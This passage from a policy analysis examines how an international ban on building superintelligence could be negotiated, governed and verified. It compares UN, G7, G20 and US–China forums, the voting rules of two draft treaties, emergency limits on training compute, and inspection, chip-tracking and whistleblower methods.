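|---|---|---|
| Canada, 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Domyn |
| Netherlands, 10 November | The same six, plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone | The same, without Sakana AI |

The Canadian list also includes four civil society groups, among them LawZero, AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

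Neither the September Call nor the Paris Declaration bans superintelligence or uses the word. A government could carry out everything in both while its companies kept trying to build superintelligence. Both would help supporters of a ban indirectly, because inspectors would need some of the same testing methods and incident reports. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' appeals in September but asked for much more, including licences, criminal liability for executives and a halt to AI that improves itself.

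Several smaller agreements followed in November, but none starts work on a treaty. On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate on testing and to seek more compatible international rules, but their *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) creates no legal obligations. The United States and nine other countries, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration on keeping sensitive AI technology out of the wrong hands (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). On 24 November, *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported plans for a five-country centre to share good practice and anticipate advances in AI.

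### The forums that already exist

| Forum | What it does on AI | Members | Power to bind states |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Assesses the evidence once a year | 40 experts | None |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Hosts discussion | All 193 UN members | None |
| UN Security Council | Holds occasional debates | 15 states, five with a veto | Can bind every UN member |
| G7 | Issues joint declarations | Seven rich democracies and the EU | None |
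| G20 | Issues joint declarations | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | None |
| Network of national testing institutes | Compares methods of testing models | Institutes from about ten governments, without China | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Will promote cooperation on innovation | 29 signatories in July 2026 | None announced |
| US–China dialogue | Exchanges views on risks and benefits | Two states | None without a new agreement |

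The UN Scientific Panel would be a poor choice to draft a treaty but could be very useful to whoever did. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations in its first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Negotiators who distrust each other's experts will need a source of facts that both sides accept, such as how fast the computation needed to build a dangerous model is falling. A panel that had written the rules could not easily be that source.

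The Global Dialogue has the widest membership but the least time. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in May 2027, and its present mandate doesn't cover any later sessions. It also has no authority to negotiate a treaty. The General Assembly would have to vote to convene a new conference to negotiate one, as it did for the ban on nuclear weapons.

Such a conference would probably spend much of its time on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries to develop and use AI, rather than on superintelligence. Before the Geneva session, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions on what the Dialogue should cover. Governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many states would therefore expect something in return for a ban, much as countries without nuclear weapons did in the 1960s. They would prefer a treaty that offered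 access to existing AI as well as restrictions.

#### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only forum in the table that could impose rules on every country without waiting for ratification. In 2004 it passed a resolution ordering all states to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could order every government to stop companies on its territory from training models above a set size, and the Council could adopt it within weeks.

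A Security Council resolution would need nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. When the Council debated AI in September 2025, according to the Stimson Center, an American think tank, the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", and Russia argued that the Council's work would duplicate efforts elsewhere. Less than a year earlier, under the previous president, the United States had taken a different position in the Council. American policy could change as quickly again, which gives campaigners some hope but also makes any American promise harder to rely on.

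The Council also seems a bad place for detailed drafting. The other 178 UN members would have no vote on rules that restrict their companies and universities, and the five permanent members could veto any later action against themselves. The Council would be more useful for extending a text the leading powers had already agreed on.

#### The G7, the G20 and the bank regulators' model

AI executives joined the G7 leaders for lunch in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026. Semafor reported that they discussed Altman's idea of a forum, possibly led by the United States, to set global standards for advanced models. An OpenAI official said afterwards that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018.

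G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the 2008 financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, who agree on standards and apply them through their own national laws. The standards need no treaty or ratification, so members can revise them at any time, which is an advantage for a technology that changes as fast as AI. The FSB cannot force members to comply, so it depends on published reviews and on each regulator's wish to prevent a crisis at home.

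That arrangement works less well for a ban. A regulator who lets a bank hold too little capital can correct the mistake later, and most of the damage may fall on the regulator's own country. If supporters of a ban are right, nobody could correct the mistake of building a superintelligence. China has also belonged to the FSB from the start, whereas Chris Lehane of OpenAI described Altman's forum as one for "the different democratic countries". OpenAI sells frontier models, and Lehane hoped that common standards would keep them available abroad. The American government had cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models the week before.

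The G20 includes China, the United States, Russia and India, so it is a better place than the G7 to begin a global agreement. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Security Council that he would make control of AI central to the G20's discussions and seek a single set of global standards. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain still planned to do so. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could stop it from setting up a drafting group. Britain would also seek safety standards rather than a ban on superintelligence, because its government opposes a ban.

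#### The testing institutes

The national testing institutes, several of which began as "AI safety institutes", employ people who know how to test AI models. Their network could write the technical parts of an agreement, and the Paris signatories want the network to make test results easier to compare. The American institute already has agreements to test models from five leading companies before release. But a ban on large training runs depends mainly on counting chips and monitoring data centres, which the institutes have much less experience doing. China is also absent from the network, and its officials would have little reason to trust methods they had no part in designing.

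#### Rival groups around Washington and Beijing

China is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, probably in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against countries "banding together" into a clique and urged them to promote open-source models. Promoting open-source models is hard to reconcile with a ban, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

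The United States leads Pax Silica, which Tanner and colleagues describe as a group of 24 signatories that works to secure supplies of chips and minerals. At the group's summit in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting growth through AI. The American government cooperates with other countries on AI, but mostly to spread American technology and keep it from rivals. At home, an executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models and ruled out compulsory licences.

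### Direct talks between the United States and China

Three days after Trump rejected an international scheme, his government announced a very modest one with China. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The American name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments, and the Chinese text uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI". Neither announcement concerns preventing superintelligence in the sense of the draft treaties.

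The two governments promised to "exchange views", and it is unclear what incidents would justify using the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts it cited thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun.

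A weak first agreement can still lead to a stronger one. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967. But by then both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and the treaty let them keep their own. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to negotiate than that treaty, its closest precedent, because it would require the two leading countries to give up something that each still hopes to gain.

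If both governments came to want a ban, the dialogue would be the natural place to settle the core terms, which are the training limits, the chip limits and what inspectors may see. A working group of perhaps a dozen countries could then take up the text, following the example of the IAEA. It would need to include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which make much of the equipment and memory for AI chips, and some large countries such as India that would object loudly to a text written by two powers. A UN conference could then adopt the result. But the text would mainly reflect American and Chinese interests, and the other countries would have to win concessions late, from two governments that had already agreed.

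### A text from 150 states without the two leaders

Suppose the superpowers never reach that point, and the General Assembly calls a conference in 2027 that the United States and China do not attend. If 150 states adopted a ban there with the same limits as the November 2025 draft, supporters would have a proper treaty in less than a year, with a larger majority than the ban on nuclear weapons had.

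The treaty would not bind either absent country, because a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it. It would also miss most of the hardware. According to the UN Scientific Panel, whose figures Tanner and colleagues cite, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries together have the remaining 10%. A ban by 150 of those other countries would therefore cover at most 10% of that computing power, compared with about 90% for a ban by just the United States and China.

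The 150 could still apply some pressure. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. Taiwan's factories make most of the advanced processors, but Taiwan is not a UN member and could not normally join. If the Dutch and South Korean governments joined and stopped exports, both leaders would struggle to expand, but the chips already in American and Chinese data centres would keep working. The Netherlands and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence. At the 2017 conference on nuclear weapons, the Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty, saying it conflicted with its duties to NATO.

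The members could also close their markets to companies that ignored the ban, a measure Aguirre wants every country to take. Losing customers in 150 countries would hurt any AI company and might frighten its investors. It would do less to stop a government project, or a company whose backers expected a superintelligence to be worth more than its current sales.

A ban on superintelligence does little good until it covers every country able to build one. Supporters might hope that public opinion would slowly make it effective, as with landmines, where trade almost ended after 1997 even though the largest military powers never joined the treaty. But each new member of the landmine treaty does some good, because a field without mines is safer whatever other countries do. France and China took 24 years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is longer than people who fear superintelligence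 expect to have.

In the meantime, the ban would restrict the 150 states while hardly protecting them. Their universities could not run more than 16 advanced chips outside supervised sites, and their companies could not train large models, while American and Chinese companies kept training them. Some members would probably leave, as Finland and its neighbours left the landmine treaty. The drafters could avoid this by writing that the limits take effect only when the United States and China have both ratified. The text would then be ready if the two governments changed their minds, and its members would lose nothing while they waited. But either government could also delay the limits indefinitely. The ban on nuclear tests has a similar clause and has still not taken effect after 30 years.

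## Which body would take the decisions

After a treaty takes effect, somebody still has to decide whether inspectors visit a suspected site, whether to tighten the training limits, who runs the staff, and whether a government has broken the rules. The two MIRI drafts give these decisions to different councils. In the September 2025 draft, 15 states vote, and in the November 2025 draft, two states have to agree.

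### Fifteen seats and no veto

Every party has one vote in the annual Conference of the ISIA, the agency in the September draft. Under Article III of *If Anyone Builds It*, the Conference elects ten members of the Executive Council for two-year terms. It can revise the annexes, which hold the technical details, only if the Council recommends the change.

The other five Council seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Security Council has the same mix of five permanent and ten elected members, but no member of the ISIA's Council has a veto. A majority can approve a challenge inspection, and two-thirds can appoint or recall the Director-General. At least ten of the 15 members must attend for a vote to be valid.

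These numbers favour the elected members. The ten of them make up exactly two-thirds of the Council, so they could meet, choose a Director-General and order an inspection in California without any permanent member. The five permanent members would need three elected allies to vote an inspection down, but only one to prevent the vote, because if six members stay away, the remaining nine are too few to hold one. Six or seven opponents of an inspection would therefore do better to skip the meeting than to attend and be outvoted.

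### What counts as a majority

The number of votes needed to approve an inspection is unclear because the article on the Council requires only "a majority" without specifying of whom.

| Majority of | Votes needed if all 15 attend and vote | If 10 attend and vote | If 10 attend and 4 of them abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Council members | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Members who attend | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Members who vote yes or no | 8 | 6 | 4 |

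Other parts of the draft suggest different voting thresholds. The article on inspections requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which suggests eight votes. Changes to the training limits require a majority of members "present and voting", which could be four votes or fewer, yet the drafters' notes on the If Anyone Builds It website describe that vote as a simple majority of Council members. The drafters also write that their voting rules follow the statute of the nuclear agency, the IAEA, whose board decides most questions by a majority of those present and voting.

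If six governments sent inspectors to an American data centre, the United States would have a respectable legal argument for turning them away. Negotiators could prevent this by adding a few words on how votes are counted. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, important decisions in the executive council of the chemical weapons body (OPCW) require two-thirds of "all its members", while those in its full conference require two-thirds of members present and voting.

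That wording can decide the result. In April 2021 the OPCW's conference voted to suspend some of Syria's rights over its use of chemical weapons. According to The Trench, a blog about disarmament, 87 states voted for the motion, 15 against, and 34 abstained. The 87 were 85% of those who voted yes or no but 64% of the states taking part, so the motion would have failed if abstentions had counted. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Under the OPCW council's voting rule, that finding would have needed 24 votes from the board's 35 members.

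When abstentions don't count, a small state can stay out of a quarrel between great powers without blocking the decision. But very few states may end up deciding. A sensible compromise would be for the ISIA to ignore abstentions but require a minimum number of yes votes, perhaps six.

### A council of two

The September drafters considered starting with only the United States and China, as the November draft does. They chose a larger body to show what a treaty could look like if leaders around the world recognised the danger. They acknowledged that a more centralised agency requires more trust between its members.

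Scher and colleagues give several reasons for the smaller council. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement could work without them, and the rules are easier to change if fewer governments have to approve. Both countries would also keep their own intelligence gathering and means of checking each other, so neither would have to give much authority to an international agency. The precedents are the missile and nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which left verification largely to the two governments.

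The two governments on the council must agree on every "proactive" decision, which covers challenge inspections, the budget, overall policy and the choice of Director-General. If they disagree, nothing changes. Either government can also veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who run the agreement from day to day. The council can invite other parties of its choice to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they cannot vote.

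Scher and colleagues expect that countries with great power or particular leverage over AI might join the council later, but they leave the choice to negotiation. Each new member would make agreement harder, because the consensus rule gives every member a veto. If each government had a 90% chance of accepting a given proposal, independently of the others, two governments would both accept it 81% of the time (0.9²), five would all accept it 59% of the time, and 15 would all accept it 21% of the time. Real governments influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative, but a council that grew much beyond two members would soon need a different voting rule.

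### Changing the limits in an emergency

Under both drafts, if waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the limits on training, the number of chips that an owner may keep outside monitored sites, and the boundaries of banned research. Any such change lasts for thirty days unless the Executive Council approves an extension.

In the September draft, the Council first tries to reach consensus. If it can't do so within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting. In the November draft, the United States and China must both approve. It is unclear whether one of them could cancel the change during the first thirty days, because the emergency clause keeps the change in effect for that period, but another clause gives each government a veto over anything the technical body decides.

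Suppose a researcher publishes a training method that needs only a tenth of the usual computation. To preserve the margin of safety, the Director-General would lower the Monitored Threshold from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP, the Strict Threshold from 10^24 to 10^23, and the chip allowance from 16 H100s to one or two. Developers could obey the new training limits immediately by stopping their larger runs, but moving the chips would take much longer. The September draft gives countries 120 days to gather their large clusters into declared sites when the treaty begins. If a second round took as long, the emergency limit would expire three months before the work was finished.

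If the Council then failed to agree, the old limits would return on day 31, even though the method was still public. This is the wrong default for a technology that keeps improving. Neither draft rules out the Director-General making the same change again for another thirty days, but governments would probably see that as an abuse. It would be safer for an emergency restriction to stay in force until the Council voted to remove it.

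Governments might dislike giving an official that much power over their industries. The September drafters recognise this, but they also think technical experts may not trust politicians to settle technical questions quickly or well. They suggest having different procedures for different definitions, depending on how much each definition matters and how fast the technology could make it outdated.

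Negotiators should also specify that the emergency power can only be used to tighten restrictions. The requirement of a security risk suggests this, but a Director-General could raise the limit by arguing that the world urgently needed a larger model to defend against cyberattacks. Thirty days is long enough to train such a model, and nobody could undo the training afterwards.

### How the nuclear and chemical agencies fill their councils

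The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. Each year the outgoing board designates the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, both worldwide and in regions that would otherwise go without a seat. It usually designates 13, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22. The leading nuclear powers therefore always have seats, although the statute doesn't name them, and a country that develops a large nuclear industry can gain one.

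The September drafters cite this board as a model but reserve seats for five named countries. They reason that the five permanent members of the Security Council were also the five original nuclear powers, without which the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have failed. That overlap does not exist in AI. Russia, which has very little of the world's AI computing power, would get a guaranteed seat, while the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, on which the chip supply depends, would have to win elections. The IAEA's method would suit AI better, even though members would argue about which countries were the most advanced.

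Taiwan, the main maker of advanced processors, would probably have no seat. Both drafts propose following the nuclear example. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by its principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement would let inspectors into Taiwan's chip factories, but Taiwan would have no vote on the rules it had to follow.

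The OPCW's executive council is larger, with 41 members, and has no permanent seats. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Western Europe and its partners have ten, Latin America and the Caribbean have seven, and Eastern Europe has five. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. As a rule, 16 of the seats go to the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions.

Under this system even a great power can lose its seat, as Russia did when it lost an election for the council in 2023. It is not among the 2024–25 members listed on the OPCW's *Executive Council* page. Russia had once declared the world's largest stockpile of chemical weapons, but the OPCW could carry on without it on the council, partly because Russia had already destroyed that stockpile under inspection. A ban on superintelligence would be at much greater risk if the United States or China lost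 its seat, so both would almost certainly need guaranteed seats.

The OPCW's council normally works by consensus. When it votes on a matter of substance, 28 of its 41 members must vote in favour, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. In a memo on voting across the whole organisation, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2021), a hawkish American think tank, counted 27 states that tended to side with Russia and 38 that often abstained. It argued that the abstainers made it harder for the council to act. In July 2020 the council set Syria a deadline to declare its remaining weapons, but the decision passed with 29 votes, one more than it needed.

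Challenge inspections, by contrast, go ahead unless three-quarters of the council, or 31 members, vote to stop them. The September drafters say they modelled their challenge inspections on the chemical convention, but they reversed this default. To block an inspection, an accused government would need 31 states to vote against it at the OPCW, but at the ISIA it would need only eight of the 15 members not to vote yes. No state had requested an OPCW challenge inspection by 2025, so the rule has never been tested in a dispute between great powers. It is still the better rule to copy, because a hidden training run could finish while a council looked for votes.

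| Council | Members | Seats for leading powers | Votes for an ordinary decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA board | 35 | Outgoing board designates the most advanced countries | Majority of those voting |
| OPCW council | 41 | None guaranteed, though 16 usually go to countries with large industries | 28 |
| ISIA council (September draft) | 15 | Five permanent | 8, or fewer on some readings |
| November draft's council | 2 at first | Both | Both |

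### Leaving decisions to regulators and scientists

Governments could also leave many of these decisions to specialists. In *A Narrow Path*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes a three-phase plan. Countries would first pass laws and set up regulators to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international institutions, including a commission to oversee the rules and a joint research project called GUARD, to keep rivalry between states from undoing the national controls. In the last phase, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that people could control.

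According to *Local Detours on A Narrow Path*, a critique that tests the plan on China, the national regulators could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals, and even dissolve a company and auction its assets, all without waiting for an international council to meet.

The plan requires these regulators to be independent of politicians. According to the critique, this is unrealistic in a one-party state. Its example is the Chinese securities regulator, which halted the stock market launch of the payments company Ant Group in 2020 after the founder's criticism of financial regulation had alarmed the central authorities. Local officials may also protect the companies that bring them investment. During a campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

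The same critique gives China's civil nuclear industry as a more hopeful example. Its national regulators belong to ministries led by the Communist Party, but they work with IAEA inspectors and have a good record. An AI treaty could require regulators to be competent and open to outside inspection, rather than politically independent. Regulators in democracies also come under pressure from companies and politicians, so the case for outside inspection applies to them as well.

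National regulators would also disagree with each other. If one country's regulator approved a training method that others considered dangerous, someone would have to settle the question for everybody. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would give that job to the network of national AI safety institutes, which could pause a company's work if the risk was unacceptable. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) would instead have three separate bodies, with a political council, a scientific commission and an agency that carries out the work.

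Separating them makes sense because scientists are better placed than diplomats to judge whether a new method has made 10^22 operations dangerous, but have no special authority to decide how much risk the world should accept. Nor do they have special authority to decide whether a poor country should give up a useful technology to reduce that risk. If scientists took those decisions too, governments would have a strong incentive to appoint scientists who shared their politics.

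### If the United States and China disagree

Suppose Chinese intelligence suspects that the American military is hiding a banned training run in one of its data centres. The United States denies it, and China asks for a challenge inspection. The two drafts would lead to very different results in this and other disputes between the two countries.

| Decision | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
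| Inspect a suspected American site | Goes ahead with a majority | The United States can block it |
| Keep an emergency restriction after thirty days | Stays with a majority of those voting | Lapses |
| Approve a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The agency's staff decide | Either country's inspectors can stop it |
| Exempt a project from the ban above 10^24 FLOP | Needs two-thirds of the Council | Either country can veto it |
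| Appoint a Director-General | Needs two-thirds of the Council | Nobody takes office |

Under the November draft, any activity that needs permission would be blocked if the United States and China disagreed, which is the safer result. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each declared run above the Monitored Threshold, so either government could stop a run it distrusted. But the same rule would let either government keep inspectors out of an undeclared site, where a government that wanted to cheat would work.

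China could keep watching the site by satellite, stop approving American training runs, or leave the agreement. A similar dispute arose under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty by testing a banned missile. The two sides never settled the complaint in the joint commission the treaty had for such cases, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

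Under the September draft, if China persuaded enough other members, the United States would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. American guards could still turn them away, but the refusal would be a clear breach. Under the November draft, the United States could vote against the inspection without breaking any rule.

Both governments would therefore put heavy pressure on the other 13 members. FDD (2021) reported that Russia had pressed states at the OPCW since 2017 to abstain or vote against American interests, and that the two-thirds rule and open ballots had let it delay the OPCW's work but not halt it. The United States and China have much more to offer or withhold than Russia does. Secret ballots would help members resist, though citizens would not know how their governments had voted.

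A bigger problem for the September draft is that the United States and China may both be unwilling to join a council that can outvote them. When states negotiated the UN Charter in 1945, the great powers insisted on a veto in the Security Council, and the smaller states accepted it because the alternative was no United Nations. The United States and China would probably insist on a veto over AI too, because their approaches are growing further apart, according to Tanner and colleagues. The November draft would require much less of both countries, so they are more likely to sign it.

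The two governments could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on inspections that nobody can block. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year at declared sites without a vote. An AI agreement could give each government fewer inspections, but at sites of its choice, with rules to protect military secrets. Another safeguard is to exclude both the accuser and the accused from the vote, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does when its council considers stopping a challenge inspection. A council of two would have nobody left to vote, so it would need a neutral panel or at least a few more members.

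### If the two agree and other states object

Suppose the United States and China cut the chip allowance from 16 H100s to two and exempt their own joint project from the ban on large training runs. India, Brazil and several European countries object that their universities would lose their computers while the two leading countries pulled further ahead.

In the November draft, the objectors have no vote on either measure. The technical body may allow training above the Strict Threshold for activities the Director-General considers safe. Only the United States and China can veto its decision, and they also appoint the Director-General. They could therefore relax the ban for themselves and keep it for everyone else, although their governments represent only about a fifth of the world's people.

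In the September draft, the exemption would need two-thirds of the Council, or ten votes if all 15 members attended, so the United States and China would have to persuade eight others. The lower chip allowance would need six other votes at full attendance. Poorer members might ask for something in return, such as access to existing models, and bargaining would take time. If the Council refused, the United States and China could still apply the lower allowance to their own chips, which would cover most of the world's supply.

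Scher and colleagues think that a determined American and Chinese coalition could bring in most other countries or suppress their AI projects. This is plausible at first, when building a dangerous model takes thousands of scarce chips. It becomes less plausible as methods improve and other countries have enough chips to build one. The United States and China would then rely on foreign police, customs officers and courts to apply the rules, and officials are unlikely to work hard to enforce rules their own government considers unfair. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device six years after the treaty opened for signature.

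Other countries are therefore more likely to cooperate if they have a say early on, but a formal vote may not be enough. A small state with no AI experts could not judge whether a proposed limit was necessary or just convenient for the leading AI states. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) calls for "a funded seat at the table for developing countries" in global AI governance. In a treaty body, the money could pay for delegates and independent technical advice, so these countries would not have to rely on American or Chinese experts.

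The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, offers a way to share power without giving every state a veto. Its members can tighten the controls on chemicals already covered with two-thirds of the votes, as long as these include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it.

An AI treaty could make it harder to relax the rules than to tighten them. The United States and China might jointly impose a temporary restriction, so that smaller states could not delay an urgent response. Exempting a project or raising a limit would require the agreement of both countries and a majority of the other members. That vote could be slow without making the world less safe, because the stricter rule would stay in force in the meantime. The two countries would give up some freedom to favour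 themselves, but they would keep their veto over any relaxation they thought dangerous.

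## Who would check that the rules are kept

A council can order an inspection only after somebody has noticed something suspicious. International inspectors working for the treaty body might notice it while visiting sites that governments have opened to them. A state's intelligence service might learn of it from a satellite image, an intercepted message or an informant, without asking anyone's permission. National regulators have the most power inside their own country because they can demand company records and send in the police, but they answer to the same government that other countries want to check.

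*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of checking partly by how much help they need from the suspected state. Satellites need none, but they show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, not what the chips inside are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore concludes that outside observation is of limited use for rules on computation, so states would have to help prove that they were complying.

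### How the November draft divides the work

| Job | National authorities | Intelligence services | Coalition Technical Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding existing chips | Make owners report them, search sales records, move chips to declared sites | Look for large undeclared sites abroad | Keeps the register and observes the moves |
| Tracking new chips | Control sales | Watch smuggling networks | Coordinates monitoring of factories and approves transfers |
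| Watching chips in use | Make operators admit inspectors | See little from outside | Coordinates permanent checks on site |
| Checking that banned research has stopped | Stay in touch with researchers, punish violations | Look for secret projects | Coordinates interviews, auditors and whistleblowers' reports |

The treaty text by Scher and colleagues gives each party 120 days to find every cluster above the chip limit and gather it into declared sites. Each party must then update its register at least every 90 days. But their own timetable for the search runs past the 120-day deadline. Authorities would register sites with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10, and those with more than 100 by day 100, but would need until the second year to find the rest. Many governments acting in good faith would therefore miss the deadline and break the treaty.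 Negotiators could avoid this by writing the staged timetable into the text.

New chips are easier to track because one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and its owner would have to give 14 days' notice before moving it. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

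Inspectors, cameras and sensors would monitor the declared sites. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and the technical body could rerun some of the work to see whether it got the same result. If no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off.

Each country would set up an agency to tell researchers what the treaty's research ban covers. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do banned research or now work close to it, track their job changes, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, and member countries would have to offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues considered paying whistleblowers but left this out of the text because a government might see it as paying its citizens to betray their country.

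National agencies do much of the routine work in this plan, but few rivals would accept their word. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, warns that companies' self-reports cannot replace outside checks. According to *Local Detours on A Narrow Path*, China enforces AI rules in campaigns, and its enforcement is "selective and uneven". The draft therefore sends foreign inspectors to observe.

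### Why the United States and China would each check for themselves

The November draft lets the United States and China each run a separate verification effort, and entitles both to everything the technical body learns. Scher and colleagues believe that each government would rely only on conclusions it reached through its own analysis. Separate efforts also provide a backup if the shared one fails. All parties would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from those satellites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their missile treaties.

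National intelligence services are also better at finding secrets. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. The paper suggests that a country with weak intelligence services could trust the United States to catch China cheating, and China to catch the United States. This works only while the two remain rivals. If they agreed to bend the rules together, no other country would have the same access to the evidence.

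Brazil and Argentina have an arrangement that avoids this problem. Since the early 1990s, a joint agency has sent Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, while the IAEA checks both countries. Each country can see for itself whether the other is complying, and other governments can rely on the IAEA, which belongs to neither. This was an easier case than AI because the two governments had already begun to end their nuclear rivalry and neither had a bomb.

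The rule that the technical body must pass everything to Washington and Beijing would also discourage people from giving it information. If Japan gave it satellite pictures of a suspicious site in China, the body would have to hand them to the Chinese government, which could work out what Japanese satellites can see. A report from a Chinese engineer would go to Beijing too. The draft protects the engineer's name, but the details might reveal who sent it. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the intelligence services' practice of letting whoever supplies a secret decide who else may see it. That practice is better than their own rule, which it contradicts.

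### What is possible now and what needs development

Baker and colleagues, three of whom work at the American research institute RAND, ask how states could check large AI projects without exposing secrets. A complete check must establish that chips are doing the work their owner declares, that the rules allow this work, that the chips are doing nothing else on a large scale, and that no large clusters have gone undeclared. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle do all of this alone. They don't specify which organisations should run the layers, so the third column below follows the November draft.

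| Layer | What it would show | Who would run it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A record, made by the chip, of the work it did | Technical body, with chip makers | Needs development; many chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Technical body | Needs development |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Whether the total amount of computing fits the declared work | Technical body | Needs development |
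| Whistleblower programmes | What insiders know about a breach | National authorities and technical body | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree | American and Chinese officials | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Each state | Already exists |

The three layers that depend on people could start soonest because they need no new equipment. Large AI projects have involved many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Nobody knows how reliably such a group would produce a whistleblower, and Baker and colleagues expect the method to weaken as AI takes over more of the work. Some insiders do seem worried. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to build the capacity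 to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. But signing a letter is much safer than reporting a secret government project.

The technical layers would give inspectors much more detail. Chips with the right security features could be the most informative, but Baker and colleagues expect today's versions to be hackable, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors could instead go on existing chips, though precise checks might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip.

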